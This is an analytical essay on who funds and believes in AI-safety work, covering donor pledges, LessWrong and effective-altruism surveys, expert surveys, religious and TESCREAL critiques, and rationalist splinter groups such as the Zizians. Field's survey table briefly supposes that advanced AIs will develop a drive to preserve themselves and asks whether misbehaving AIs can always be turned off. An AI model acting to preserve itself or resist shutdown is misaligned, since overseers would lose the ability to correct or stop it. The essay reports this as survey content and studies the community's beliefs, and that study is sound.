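Open Philanthropy, for comparison, had given a little over $4 billion to all causes by late 2025, when it renamed itself Coefficient Giving. Amodei also wrote that employees had promised shares worth billions, which the company would match. In its early years Anthropic offered to match employees' donations of shares three to one, on up to half of their holding. It later reduced the match to one to one, on up to a quarter.

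The founders can still change their minds, and the sums depend on the share price, which fell below the offer price within a week and then recovered. Even if they all keep their word, each would have about $4 billion left. They also haven't promised to spend the money on AI safety. Amodei writes at length about disease and poverty in his essays, and many of the staff came from effective altruism, whose members have always given to global health as well.

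The older donors still direct much of their money to AI. Coefficient Giving, which Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna continue to fund, pays for technical safety research, policy work and training for people entering the field. In early 2025 it invited researchers to apply for about $40 million in grants for technical work alone. Like the companies, it has mostly treated alignment as a problem people can make progress on while AI advances.

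Tallinn gives mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Several advisers estimate how much good each extra dollar would do at each applicant, and a program combines their estimates into a set of grants, which came to about $34 million in 2025. He has moved much closer to MIRI. He has said he wants measures including certificates for data centres, speed limits on training and a global off-switch. A grant from his fund matched the first $1.6 million of MIRI's fundraiser in late 2025, which had a target of $6 million.

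Tallinn led the first investment in Anthropic and also helps to pay people who want governments to shut such companies down. These choices are consistent if he thinks a halt is the best outcome and having a careful company in the lead is the second best. The new money could still put groups that want a halt in an awkward position. If Anthropic's founders and staff become the main donors to AI safety, as the size of their pledges suggests they could, those groups will be asking them to donate shares that would lose much of their value if the groups succeeded.

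## Who the believers are: surveys and fieldwork

Only a few dozen people founded or financed the leading AI companies, but thousands of others read the same blogs. Since 2009, volunteers have surveyed these readers about who they are, what they expect of AI and how much money they donate.

### Readers of LessWrong

Anyone who sees the link can take the LessWrong survey. Scott Alexander ran it in its early years, and a volunteer who helps organise rationalist meetups has run it recently. It had 166 respondents in 2009, 1,090 in 2011 (about one for every hundred monthly visitors) and a record 3,083 in 2016, but only 61 in 2020, 558 in 2023 and 279 in 2024. In 2023 three-quarters of respondents followed a link on LessWrong itself, and most of the rest came from Discord chat groups. LessWrong's *Surveys*, an index of such projects, lists another census that opened in December 2025, but no results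 from it.

Alexander's *2014 Survey Results* are a useful starting point because they predate OpenAI. The percentages below exclude people who skipped the question.

| | 2014 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 1,503 | 558 | 279 |
| Median age | 26 | 29 | 31 |
| Male at birth | 88% | 89% | 92% |
| Bachelor's degree or higher | 66% | 70% | 70% |
| Work or study in computing | 43% | 56% | 58% |
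| Work or study in AI | 3% | 16% | 15% |
| Atheist | 81% | 78% | 78% |
| Have read nearly all the Sequences | 29% | 38% | 41% |
| Median date for the singularity | 2090 | 2040 | 2040 |

The median age rose by five years in a decade. It would have risen by ten if the same people had kept answering, so younger people must have kept joining. About 63 percent of the 2024 respondents grew up in families that believed in God, which means many of the atheists had left a religion.

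The share of respondents in AI grew fivefold. Some may have read about AI on LessWrong and then changed careers, while others may have worked in AI first and found the site through colleagues. The surveys had no question about which came first.

LessWrong members' expected date for the singularity moved fifty years earlier. Nearly all of that change came between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, a period that began before the first GPT and ended with the release of ChatGPT. AI researchers with no connection to LessWrong also predicted earlier dates after ChatGPT, so the site's members were probably responding to the same events. Members' forecasts have not converged. In 2024 the middle half of their answers ran from 2032 to 2060, a slightly wider range than the year before. In 2023 the median respondent expected AI to do the intellectual work of human experts by 2030.

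All these figures depend on what people chose to report. In 2024 the average reported IQ was 137, but only 66 of the 279 respondents gave a score, and people with high scores have more reason to remember them. In 2023 two respondents said they were practically certain that Barack Obama was secretly a hippopotamus, although everyone who answered the final question said they had been honest.

Most respondents also had much looser ties to the community than the rationalists who shared houses in Berkeley. In 2024, 65 percent had never been to a LessWrong meetup, even though they were keen enough to answer a hundred questions. About 13 percent had found a job or an employee through the community, and 9 percent had dated someone they met there.

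### Blog readers and effective altruists

Alexander's own blog has a much larger survey, which he emails to every subscriber. The survey had 649 respondents in 2014, when the blog was called Slate Star Codex, and 8,043 in 2020 (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2020). Alexander renamed the blog Astral Codex Ten in 2021, and *ACX Survey Results 2025* reports 5,975 participants.

Many people who receive the email only want to enjoy the writing. Of roughly 5,500 who answered a question about identity, 13 percent called themselves rationalists, 44 percent said "sorta" and 44 percent said no. Only 12 percent fully identified as effective altruists. Three-quarters had never attended one of the blog's meetups. Describing Alexander's readers as members of a movement is therefore accurate for about an eighth of them, or just over half if those who said "sorta" are included.

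The samples also overlap. In *2022 Survey Results*, 48 percent of the 186 LessWrong respondents had also taken the Astral Codex Ten survey that year. Combining the surveys would count many people twice, and agreement between them is weaker evidence than if they had reached different people.

The research group Rethink Priorities runs a survey of effective altruists. In an early survey of the movement, the three most common ways people had first heard of effective altruism were LessWrong, friends and Giving What We Can. The most recent respondents are still mostly white and male, and a large share attended top universities. They are older than before, and fewer are students. About 40 percent fewer people answered in 2024 than in 2022. If the least committed stopped answering first, the sample would look more committed even if nobody had become more so.

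Rethink Priorities' *Demographics* addresses part of this problem. It groups respondents to the 2020 survey by how they reached it, then compares the groups' involvement in the movement, the share of income they gave and the priority they put on long-term risks such as AI. If people who came through one newsletter care far more about AI than the others, the overall result depends on how widely that newsletter advertised the survey. The comparison can reveal this distortion, but it leaves out people who saw links to the survey and didn't respond.

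### How many put AI first, and how many gave

In 2014 Alexander asked LessWrong's readers which kind of global catastrophe worried them most. An engineered pandemic came first with 310 votes, followed by hostile or indifferent AI with 244 and nuclear war with 239. Fewer than one in five respondents chose AI, although Yudkowsky had built the site partly to recruit people to that cause.

They were friendlier to MIRI than this suggests. Their average agreement with its mission was 3.9 on a scale from 1 to 5, though they rated its effectiveness at only 3.2. Someone can think AI is worth working on without thinking it the most likely disaster, and even someone who believes both may not trust one small institute to prevent it.

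Ten years later, 24 percent of respondents considered themselves members of the AI alignment community, 29 percent said "sorta", and 47 percent said no. In the 2023 survey, many people named the AI content as both the best and the worst thing about LessWrong.

Far fewer respondents donated than agreed. In 2014 the median respondent had given $100 to charity in the past year, but at least three-quarters had given nothing to either MIRI or CFAR, the rationality training centre. Donations to the two still averaged $512 across the 1,011 people who answered, for a total of about $517,000, or a quarter of all the charitable giving they reported.

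A few large donors must account for much of it. From the average gift m and the standard deviation s, a measure of how widely the gifts varied, one can work out a minimum for the largest:

largest gift ≥ (s² + m²)/m = (5,517² + 512²)/512 ≈ $60,000

At least one respondent therefore reported giving about $60,000 or more, though that answer may have been a joke. The institute's accounts also showed that it depended on a few donors, although the largest may never have filled in a survey.

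Giving was only weakly related to belief. Alexander listed correlations between the answers, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. People who agreed with MIRI tended to be more worried about a global catastrophe, as one would expect. Alexander took the negative correlation of 0.17 to mean the opposite and thought it odd. But the question, as earlier surveys had worded it, asked for the chance that humanity would get through to 2100 without such a catastrophe.

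People who were more worried also tended to give more to MIRI and CFAR, but the correlation was only 0.13, so differences in worry statistically accounted for less than 2 percent of the differences in giving. Alexander's list of correlations, which goes down to about 0.1, does not include one between agreement with MIRI's mission and gifts to MIRI. A few very large gifts can distort a correlation, so the true connection may be stronger. Even so, most people who accepted the argument did not donate.

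The same list offers a rough test of whether more involved members believe more strongly. Members of LessWrong earn karma when others vote for what they write, and no correlation between karma and agreement with MIRI was large enough to make the list. But at least half of the respondents had no karma, so this is poor evidence about the most active members. Older respondents agreed with MIRI slightly less than younger ones.

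The picture is hard to update from the later surveys. In 2024 the median respondent gave $300 to charity and the average was about $7,100, but the survey had no question about how much went to AI. Of those asked about Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong, 82 percent had never given it anything.

### Changing minds or keeping believers

In 2014, people who agreed with MIRI were also more likely to expect cryonics to work, to think that someone alive at the time would reach the age of 1,000, and to favour the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. Alexander called this an "Agrees with the Sequences" factor. Quantum mechanics has no obvious bearing on whether AI is dangerous, so the beliefs probably have a common cause. Yudkowsky may have persuaded his readers of all of them, or people already drawn to such ideas may have been more likely to keep reading him.

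A single survey cannot distinguish the two, because sceptics may leave faster than believers. People did leave LessWrong at different rates. Alexander's figures for 2012 suggest that about 75 percent of the people who had written for the site's main page had also taken the survey a year earlier, compared with about 25 percent of those who only read the site. Selection could therefore have had a large effect, but these figures do not establish that the people who left were sceptics.

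The 2024 survey included a small experiment on probability estimates. The organiser divided respondents by whether their birthday fell on an odd or even date. One group estimated the chances of new Trump tariffs and of federal spending cuts separately, and the other estimated the chance of both together. The first group gave the cuts an average chance of 23 percent, while the second gave tariffs and cuts together 26 percent, even though two events together cannot be more likely than either one alone. This looks like the conjunction fallacy, which Yudkowsky had warned against. Among respondents who had read nearly all of his Sequences, the joint estimate was correctly lower, at 19 percent against 23 percent for the cuts alone.

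Both gaps are small enough to be due to chance. A larger sample would not solve the main problem. The organiser assigned the questions at random, but respondents chose whether to read several thousand pages of Yudkowsky, and careful thinkers may be more likely to finish. The organiser recognised this problem, and *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* invited people on the edges of the community to take part as a comparison group. But they had also volunteered, and had already met many of the same ideas.

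A better study would question people when they first open an account, before they have read much, and again every year, even if they leave. If those who leave were sceptical on the first day, the community is mainly filtering people, and if those who stay change their answers, it is also persuading them. In both 2014 and 2024, about half of LessWrong's survey respondents had taken an earlier survey, so the organisers could have linked many of their answers with a private code. Surveys of AI researchers have already done something similar. According to a team member's comment on *2022 AI expert survey results*, researchers who had taken part in 2016 received exactly the same questions in 2019.

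To find out how the community itself affects people, researchers would also need a lottery. Suppose a fellowship has 400 suitable applicants and 200 places. The organisers could draw the winners at random and survey all 400 two years later, including people who turned down a place. If 40 percent of the winners and 30 percent of the losers then put AI first, the ten-point gap would be about twice its standard error of 4.7 points, just enough to suggest a real effect. Records of donations would be better than people's memories of what they gave. The organisers could still fill all 200 places, but they would have to give up choosing the applicants they liked best.

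### Studying the community at work

In 2023 Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied how the AI safety community operates. They treated it as an "epistemic community", a group whose members share a goal and standards for what counts as knowledge, and examined four of its activities: online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions.

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Serena Oduro (2026) summarise Ahmed and colleagues' account of the community. Its members share a commitment to preventing long-term catastrophes, use common methods and have overlapping funders. Their field grew up mainly outside universities and has its own vocabulary and essential reading. Ahmed and colleagues also point out that what counts as catastrophic depends on who defines it.

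Their account helps to explain how belief can keep attracting funding. A donor pays for a forum, a fellowship or a prize, people there write about the risks of AI, and the donor consults them before making the next grant. Open Philanthropy did much the same when it relied on advisers who worked at OpenAI. This arrangement can use scarce expertise efficiently, since few other people had studied the subject. It can also reinforce the members' assumptions, because people who think the subject is a mistake seldom apply for the fellowship. A study of what members do together cannot establish how much membership changes anyone's mind, because it has no comparison group of people who left or never joined.

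Silva and Oduro used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Papers on AI safety rose from 0.5 percent of the total to 6.4 percent, or from about 35 a year to about 1,300, and overtook papers on AI ethics. The two fields study different things, and 78 percent of the ethics papers mentioned direct harm to society, compared with 11 percent of the safety papers. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race.

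The models read only titles and abstracts, and the totals depend on how the researchers defined safety. Their definition includes securing AI against misuse, which someone can work on without expecting superintelligence. The growth therefore shows that the community's subject has become ordinary academic work, but it doesn't show that 1,300 teams share the community's beliefs. Silva and Oduro also cite a 2026 study by Roytburg and Miller, who mapped which researchers write papers together and found that safety and ethics researchers largely work apart. People who rarely work together have fewer chances to persuade one another, though the map doesn't show whether the disagreement or the separation came first.

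### AI researchers outside the community

People who work on long-term AI safety tend to be more worried than other AI researchers, but they disagree with one another. In 2021 Rob Bensinger of MIRI surveyed about 117 of them on how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe, and 44 replied, according to *Predict responses to the "existential risk from AI" survey*. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results* had correctly predicted that MIRI's staff would give much higher figures than the other respondents.

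In February 2026 the organisers of an event polled attendees about existential risk. The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median chance of 25 percent that humanity would die out or permanently lose control of its future by 2100. AI researchers gave a median of about 5 percent for outcomes as bad as extinction in a large survey that Katja Grace and colleagues published in 2024 (reported in AlexChalk, 2025, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*). The differences in questions and dates are hardly enough to explain the fivefold gap.

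In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field tried to find out what causes such gaps. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and received 111 responses. He defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists, and asked respondents to rate nine statements from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement). The table gives six of the statements, with the share of all respondents who agreed and the average rating in each group.

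| Statement | Agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.9 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| People generally overstate catastrophic risks | 43% | 1.6 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| We can always turn off AIs that misbehave | 35% | 1.3 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Advanced AIs will develop a drive to preserve themselves | 51% | 3.7 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
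| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.7 | 4.0 | 3.7 |

The groups hardly differ on whether AIs will try to preserve themselves, but they differ much more on whether people could switch such an AI off and whether existing methods lead to AGI. At least 20 percent thought the risks overstated but still thought researchers should be concerned, since 43 percent held the first view and 77 percent the second.

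Field found two clusters of respondents, those who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an agent people may fail to control. He suspects that many in the first cluster have never encountered the arguments for the second view. Only 21 percent of respondents knew much about instrumental convergence, the argument in Bostrom's book about why machines would protect themselves and acquire resources. (Field's abstract says that only 21 percent had heard of it, but his detailed results give this as the share who knew it well or fairly well.) Just 8 percent knew much about coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal. Of those who knew about scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI that is more capable than its supervisors, 15 percent thought we could always turn a bad AI off, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

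On these figures, ignorance of the arguments is a weak explanation. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and disagreeing that people overstate the risks was 0.23, which accounts for about 5 percent of the variation. The correlation may also arise because people who already fear AI have a reason to read about it. The sample also has problems, since nine in ten people did not reply and most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship in Cambridge that also supported Field's study. The safety researchers' average ratings are all exact multiples of one-seventh, so their column probably covers only seven people.

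Field also ran a small experiment in which he randomly assigned respondents one of four short passages: a warning about AI by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, a vivid scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or an ordinary magazine article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Respondents then rated the statements again. They became slightly more concerned, but the changes were too small to rule out chance, and the alarming passages raised concern no more than the magazine article did.

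Only 87 people got that far, about 22 per passage, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. The reading also took less than five minutes, whereas MIRI's anonymous 2013 donor had thought the matter over for four months.

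## Outside explanations: religion, ideology and group pressure

Field's respondents hardly changed their minds after reading a warning about AI, and most of the LessWrong members who agreed with MIRI sent it no money. Good arguments may therefore only partly explain why some people gave so much. Scholars of religion have compared the singularity to the Kingdom of God, two critics of the AI industry have traced singularitarian beliefs to eugenics, and a rationalist writer has investigated a few small groups in which believers came to serious harm.

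### Salvation by software

In *Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2008), Robert Geraci, who studies religion, picked out three elements of ancient Jewish and Christian texts such as 1 Enoch and the Book of Revelation: believers feel alienated from the world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect to live there in purified bodies. He found all three in popular science books by Kurzweil and by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had first written about moving minds into machines for the magazine Analog in 1978. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) took the comparison further and is the source for most of the table.

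| | Ancient apocalypses | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong | Evil rules the world | Bodies learn slowly, forget and die |
| What puts it right | God, soon | Evolution and technology, within decades |
| The new world | A kingdom free from evil | A virtual world whose minds spread through the universe |
| Immortality | In glorified bodies | As software copied from the brain |
| The dead | God raises them | Computers simulate them |
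| Who can see it coming | People to whom God has revealed the plan | People who understand exponential growth |

Kurzweil had called his own work a "spiritual quest". Geraci thought other commentators had missed how honest Kurzweil was about this, and he did not accuse anyone of hiding it.

The comparison works best for people who think the future is settled. In the ancient texts God has already decided how history ends, and Moravec and Kurzweil think technology will lead to a particular outcome whatever anyone does. The Singularity Institute's donors gave because they thought the outcome was still undecided. Religious believers sometimes spend heavily even when they cannot change what is coming. Some followers of the radio preacher Harold Camping used up their savings to advertise that Judgment Day would fall on 21 May 2011, because they hoped to save the people who listened. But the institute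 never offered its donors better treatment after the Singularity, and the *Singularitarian Principles* required that everyone share the same fate.

MIRI's present forecast fits the pattern even less well. Geraci, in *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity*, points out that most "apocalyptic" Hollywood films aren't really apocalyptic, because they show the end of the world without the better one that believers expect to follow. MIRI likewise predicts that a superintelligence built today would kill everyone, including the people who predicted it.

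The anthropologist Beth Singler found a closer parallel in Roko's post. Pascal argued that people should wager on God's existence because an infinite reward outweighs anything they could lose by believing. Roko's readers must similarly weigh the cost of a donation against the threat of an enormous punishment. In *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, Singler (2017) treats the expectation of such a being as "implicit religion" and finds it significant that this expectation arose in a community that openly derides religion. Some LessWrong members noticed the likeness themselves and remembered hearing much the same story in Sunday school. However, the post is a poor example for explaining funding, because nobody is known to have donated on account of it.

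### Does the resemblance count against the beliefs?

Singularitarians tried early on to keep mysticism out, and the *Principles* stated that the singularity had to come about by natural means, though such a rule doesn't guarantee that people follow it. A belief can also look religious and still be true, and most of Geraci's work leaves open whether the predictions are accurate.

Geraci was less neutral in a later essay, *Engineering Prophecies*, where he argued that the parallels do cast doubt on the predictions, since no apocalyptic vision has ever come true. The long record of failed prophecies does show that people often predict the end of the world without good evidence, so a prediction alone should persuade nobody. But the record cannot settle a case where there is evidence to examine. It is also weaker evidence against predictions of extinction than it seems, because nobody would be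 left to count one that came true.

Geraci accepted that people can measure technical progress, unlike a religious vision. But in 2018 he wrote that the future Moravec predicted seemed little closer than it had in the 1980s. Kurzweil was then leading a Google team that made software to suggest quick replies to emails, and Geraci thought the leap from such software to godlike machines was greater than advocates admitted. Since then, programs that write replies have developed into agents that complete several hours of AI research unaided. But nobody has moved a mind into a computer, so recent progress supports the forecasts of machine intelligence much more than the promise of immortality.

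*The Eschatological Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compares AI to movements that expect the second coming of Christ, which tend to flourish in troubled times, and observes that human-level AI always seems to be in the future. But in the LessWrong surveys, the expected date has not simply receded as time passed. In 2014 the median respondent put the singularity 76 years away, and in 2024 only 16, or around 2040. Religious movements sometimes bring their dates forward too, so the shift doesn't show that 2040 is right.

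Another essay, *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, compares predictions by evangelical Christians, climate scientists and AI researchers. It suggests that religious narratives may have led the philosopher Toby Ord to overrate the danger of AI relative to climate change. Climate scientists are a useful comparison because they also warn of disaster and ask people to change their ways. People have to judge both climate and AI forecasts by the measurements, not by how biblical they sound.

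### What religion explains about the money

According to the publisher's description of Geraci's 2010 book, also called *Apocalyptic AI*, these ideas influenced what the US National Science Foundation chose to fund. In his article from the same year, Geraci gave examples of their effect on public money. Kurzweil spoke to Congress in support of a nanotechnology programme, and Geraci credits him and other advocates with persuading Congress to double its spending on nanotechnology research. Google and several entrepreneurs paid for Singularity University, which opened on a NASA campus. More than 1,200 people applied for the 40 places on its first graduate course.

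The university is a clear case, because it used Kurzweil's books as textbooks. Congress is a weaker case, because many people wanted better materials and medicines from nanotechnology and had no interest in the singularity. Geraci also found the ideas less important in laboratories than in public life. When he visited the robotics institute at Carnegie Mellon University, where Moravec had worked, many people told him they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims.

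Geraci contrasted the West with Japan, where Shinto priests sometimes performed rituals for new factory robots and few people expected machines to bring about the end of the world. If the Jewish and Christian background were the main reason for pursuing superintelligence, interest should be lower in countries without it. But Chinese companies now also pursue general AI, though they may only be following American ones.

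Religion helps to explain why the cause appealed to private donors. Someone who hopes to keep his grandparents alive until Apotheosis, as Yudkowsky did in 2000, wants what many religions have promised. But religion explains the pattern of gifts less well, because churches usually collect small sums from many members, whereas the institute depended on a few rich people. Some of them also had worldly reasons. Thiel lost interest in buying more of DeepMind when it became expensive, although a believer in imminent salvation would have cared little about the price.

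### Seven movements, one acronym

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres looked for the cause in ideology. Torres had spent about a decade in the movement before coming to see it as dangerous. The two coined "TESCREAL" from the initials of transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's description of cosmism, people will merge with technology and many of them will live on in virtual worlds. Longtermism is the view that the effects of our actions on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* is one of its founding texts.

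Torres explained the idea in June 2023 in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, and Gebru and Torres published the full paper in April 2024. They argue that the seven movements grew out of one another, share many members, and look forward to a future in which superintelligent AI helps an enormous number of "posthumans" fill the universe. They see this vision as a central reason why companies are trying to build general AI. Gebru and Torres analysed the writings of leading figures, investigative reporting on who funded whom, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism.

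*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarises the two parts of the claim about eugenics. The first is that the seven movements descend from eugenics. Early eugenicists wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children. One of them, the biologist Julian Huxley, was also an early transhumanist and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. A second wave of eugenics began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it possible in theory to improve people within a single generation. Gebru and Torres regard the seven movements as examples of this second wave.

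Gebru and Torres also argue that the old prejudices survive in the movements, citing their preoccupation with IQ and statements by prominent members. Bostrom, for example, once wrote to the Extropians' mailing list that black people were less intelligent than white people, and used a racial slur. He apologised in 2023 and said he rejected the message, but Torres objects that he did not withdraw the claim about race and intelligence.

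Tracing an idea back to eugenicists proves little by itself. Francis Galton, who named eugenics, also introduced the statistical idea of correlation, and people who calculate correlations today do not thereby adopt his views on breeding. The argument for an intelligence explosion also has other origins. I. J. Good came to it through early computing, and AI researchers set out to match human intelligence in the 1950s, decades before the Extropian mailing list began. Evidence that prejudice survives in the movement is more relevant, but quotations from a few leaders cannot show how common their views are among thousands of members.

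Silva and Oduro, who accept the eugenics argument, tested a narrower claim about what AI safety researchers neglect, and said beforehand which results would count against it. Of the 254 papers about race in their sample, only 3 described racial harm as a safety problem. They also observe that most AI companies' safety frameworks set no level of discrimination at which the company must act. The neglect is real, but it need not come from eugenics. Over half of the papers on race appeared at three AI ethics conferences, so some of the gap may reflect a division of labour between AI ethics and AI safety.

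Gebru and Torres also argue, without relying on history, that engineers can test a program that reads X-rays because they know what it is for, but nobody can design a complete test for a machine that is supposed to do everything. They therefore consider general AI unsafe by design and want researchers to build systems with a definite purpose. Companies do test their models for particular dangers, such as help with cyberattacks, but they cannot list every use in advance. Gebru's institute, DAIR, adds in *The TESCREAL Bundle* that companies use talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to escape responsibility for the harm they already do.

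### Shared premises and opposite conclusions

*The “TESCREAL” Bungle* gives the fullest reply. Ozy Brennan, who wrote it, is a rationalist, and it appeared in Asterisk, a magazine with links to effective altruism, so this is an insider's defence. Brennan accepts that the acronym helps outsiders notice assumptions that people in Silicon Valley seldom state. A medieval peasant who heard Republicans and Democrats arguing would be struck by how much they agreed on, such as choosing leaders by voting. Similarly, Yudkowsky and Marc Andreessen both think that AI will largely determine the future and that humanity's descendants should spread to the stars. But Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research indefinitely, while Andreessen thinks delay will kill people.

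Brennan mainly objects that Torres treats everyone who holds one of these beliefs as if they held them all. Many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman, and others spend their money on malaria nets. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, has said he has never met a cosmist. Brennan also thinks the important disagreement is about facts. Whether people put AI ahead of climate change depends on whether they expect AI to cause human extinction within thirty years, whatever they think about distant generations.

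The reply is less convincing about extreme reasoning. Torres fears that people who imagine a future with trillions of happy lives will accept almost any sacrifice to protect it. Brennan answers that philosophers treat such conclusions as paradoxes to be solved, and that no significant number of people have rebuilt their lives around a one-in-a-billion chance. That may be true of the 2020s, when many believers think catastrophe is likely. But most of the Singularity Institute supporters Karnofsky met had relied on this kind of reasoning about tiny chances.

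The thesis also doesn't easily explain why some people who share the vision oppose building superintelligence. Torres argues that believers in paradise have the most to lose if AI goes wrong. This is reasonable, but then the same ideology leads some people to build superintelligence and others to try to ban it, so something else must determine which they do. Beliefs about takeoff and alignment are the obvious candidates. Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, and so is closer to MIRI on policy than Anthropic is.

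Gebru and Torres are largely right about funding in the early years. Tallinn, Musk and Bankman-Fried put money into AI companies because of beliefs the acronym covers, when few other investors were interested. Jaiswal reports Gebru and Torres's estimate that eight current and former billionaires, including these three, have contributed tens of billions of dollars to the "bundle". That total probably includes investments as well as gifts, since it is several times what Open Philanthropy had given to all causes by late 2025.

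The thesis explains later funding less well. Torres grants that Microsoft and Google also seek profit, but calls the ideology "no less integral". That was a fair description of OpenAI in 2015, but not of Anthropic's later funding rounds, which were far larger than the two that believers led. Investors can want shares in a fast-growing company without ever having heard of longtermism.

### Science fiction and the critics of 2026

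The science writer Adam Becker has a simpler explanation for the early funding. According to a book review on the site The Memory Cache, he argues in *More Everything Forever* (2025) that men who loved science fiction as boys became rich enough to pay for the future they had read about. This fits the record of gifts better than a mass religion does, because it requires only a few very rich enthusiasts. It doesn't explain why they chose AI over the many other things in science fiction, though several of them also paid for rockets and longevity research.

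Becker also argues that the beliefs are wrong. According to Grossman's review of *More Everything Forever*, he expects Moore's law to end, as all exponential trends do. He also concludes that AGI is a long way off, because physics and scarce resources set limits and people understand so little about the brain. He is right about Moore's law, and this weakens Kurzweil's predictions, which rely on smooth curves. It weakens Good's argument less, because that argument needs only enough growth for machines to take over research from people. Becker's forecast about AGI looks less plausible now, because companies built their present systems without understanding the brain, and those systems already do part of the companies' own research.

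Jacob Coxon's resignation that September drew wider attention to these communities. A writer for the political news site Talking Points Memo noted that Coxon had spent his formative years in London's rationalist subculture. The writer called the popular versions of effective altruism, rationalism and longtermism (which he abbreviated as "ERL") a mixture of absurd ideas, and was worried that so many of the people who predict disaster hold them. But he added that "we can't go from ERL is absurd to AI is fine".

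Both of these points are reasonable. If a hundred researchers learned to fear AI from the same few authors, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among a hundred people who reached the conclusion separately. Outsiders should therefore give more weight to researchers with no ties to the community. Those researchers are less worried on average, but their median estimate of a roughly 5 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction is still alarming.

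### When the stakes justify anything

*Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, also by Brennan, is the most revealing account of how the beliefs can go wrong. It draws on what ten people told Brennan about their experiences in or around groups that had broken away from the rationalist community or formed at its edges. Brennan knew several of them personally, including former partners and the father of a child's friend. This made people unusually frank, but the sample is small and comes from one person's acquaintances.

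Many academics who study such groups blame the harm on manipulation and treat the beliefs as an excuse. Most of Brennan's interviewees blamed the beliefs themselves. Brennan describes two habits that rationalists admire: "taking ideas seriously", which means acting on everything a belief implies, and "agency", which means pursuing a goal even by unusual methods. A person with both habits will act on a mistaken argument that most people would only find interesting.

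Very high stakes can seem to justify acting on a doubtful argument. Suppose that an argument has ten steps and someone is 90 percent sure of each, if the earlier ones are right. The conclusion then has about a 35 percent chance of being true. That would be too low for an ordinary decision, but it can seem high enough when humanity's survival is at stake. An outsider might point out that one of the steps is wrong, but a person who has stopped talking to outsiders and thinks society's experts can't reason is unlikely to hear it.

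People who distrust experts don't necessarily think for themselves. Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher who knew people in two of the groups, told Brennan that members hand their thinking over to others, "but not to the typical authorities".

### Leverage Research, Black Lotus and the Zizians

Leverage Research was an independent organisation that tried to produce a complete theory of psychology. Its staff diagrammed one another's beliefs and held "debugging" sessions that could last for hours. Some began to use "demons" as a metaphor for mental processes that seemed to pass from one person to another, and over time many came to think the occult had real power. Staff lived together, mostly dated one another, and relied on Leverage for meals, transport and help with their post. Research groups kept their work secret from each other, so the healthier ones could not correct the others. Interviewees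 blamed no single leader, and remembered the groups with practical aims, such as starting a cryptocurrency, as much more normal.

Black Lotus was a camp at the Burning Man festival, led by Brent Dill, with a philosophy based partly on a role-playing game. Interviewees accused Dill of manipulation and abuse, and Brennan describes him as an alleged rapist but cites no court finding. Dill persuaded some followers that he was a genius who would achieve extraordinary things once he stopped being depressed, and that his recovery was therefore worth any amount of their time and money. The case for a $10 million gift to reduce the risk of extinction uses the same reasoning. In both cases, people give up something certain for an enormous possible benefit, and nobody can check the probability of getting it.

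Dill also had a way of manufacturing agreement. When a follower objected to something he had done, he asked several others for their opinion and sent only one who took his side to talk to the objector. If each person he asked had a one in four chance of agreeing with him, he would find at least one supporter among four people

1 − 0.75^4 ≈ 68 percent

of the time. The objector would hear that a friend had thought it over and agreed with Dill, and would not hear from the three who did not.

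The Zizians, a loose group of vegan anarchist transhumanists named after a blogger called Ziz, are the only violent case of the three. Brennan connects them with six violent deaths. When the article appeared in August 2025, a man was accused of murdering Curtis Lind, the main witness in a case against several members. Brennan also attributes the stabbing of a landlord and a gunfight with police to members, but reports no verdict on any of these events.

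Brennan attributes the violence to an obscure version of decision theory in which people should always escalate when someone threatens them. The idea starts from the sensible point that nobody gains by blackmailing a person who never gives in. But a reputation for escalating deters only people who know about it and change their behaviour because of it. A police officer who stops a car probably doesn't know that the driver follows this policy, so the policy leads to a fight without preventing the stop. Roko's argument fails for the same reason.

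The Zizians are also a difficult case for the theory of group pressure. The man accused of killing Lind seems to have had little contact with Ziz beyond reading her blog. If the accusation is true, ideas may have influenced him without any group to enforce them. Brennan admits that any account of the Zizians is speculative, because there are no former members to interview.

### How common, and who paid

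Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen such groups and says that some did no harm beyond spreading bad opinions. Even if each had thirty members, they would total 180 people, fewer than one for every 500 who visited LessWrong in a typical month of 2011. One interviewee doubted that rationalists are more prone to abuse and violence than anyone else, and thought their cases just make better stories. Whether rationalists are more prone to either is still an open question, because nobody has compared them with similar young people who moved to an expensive city to join some other cause.

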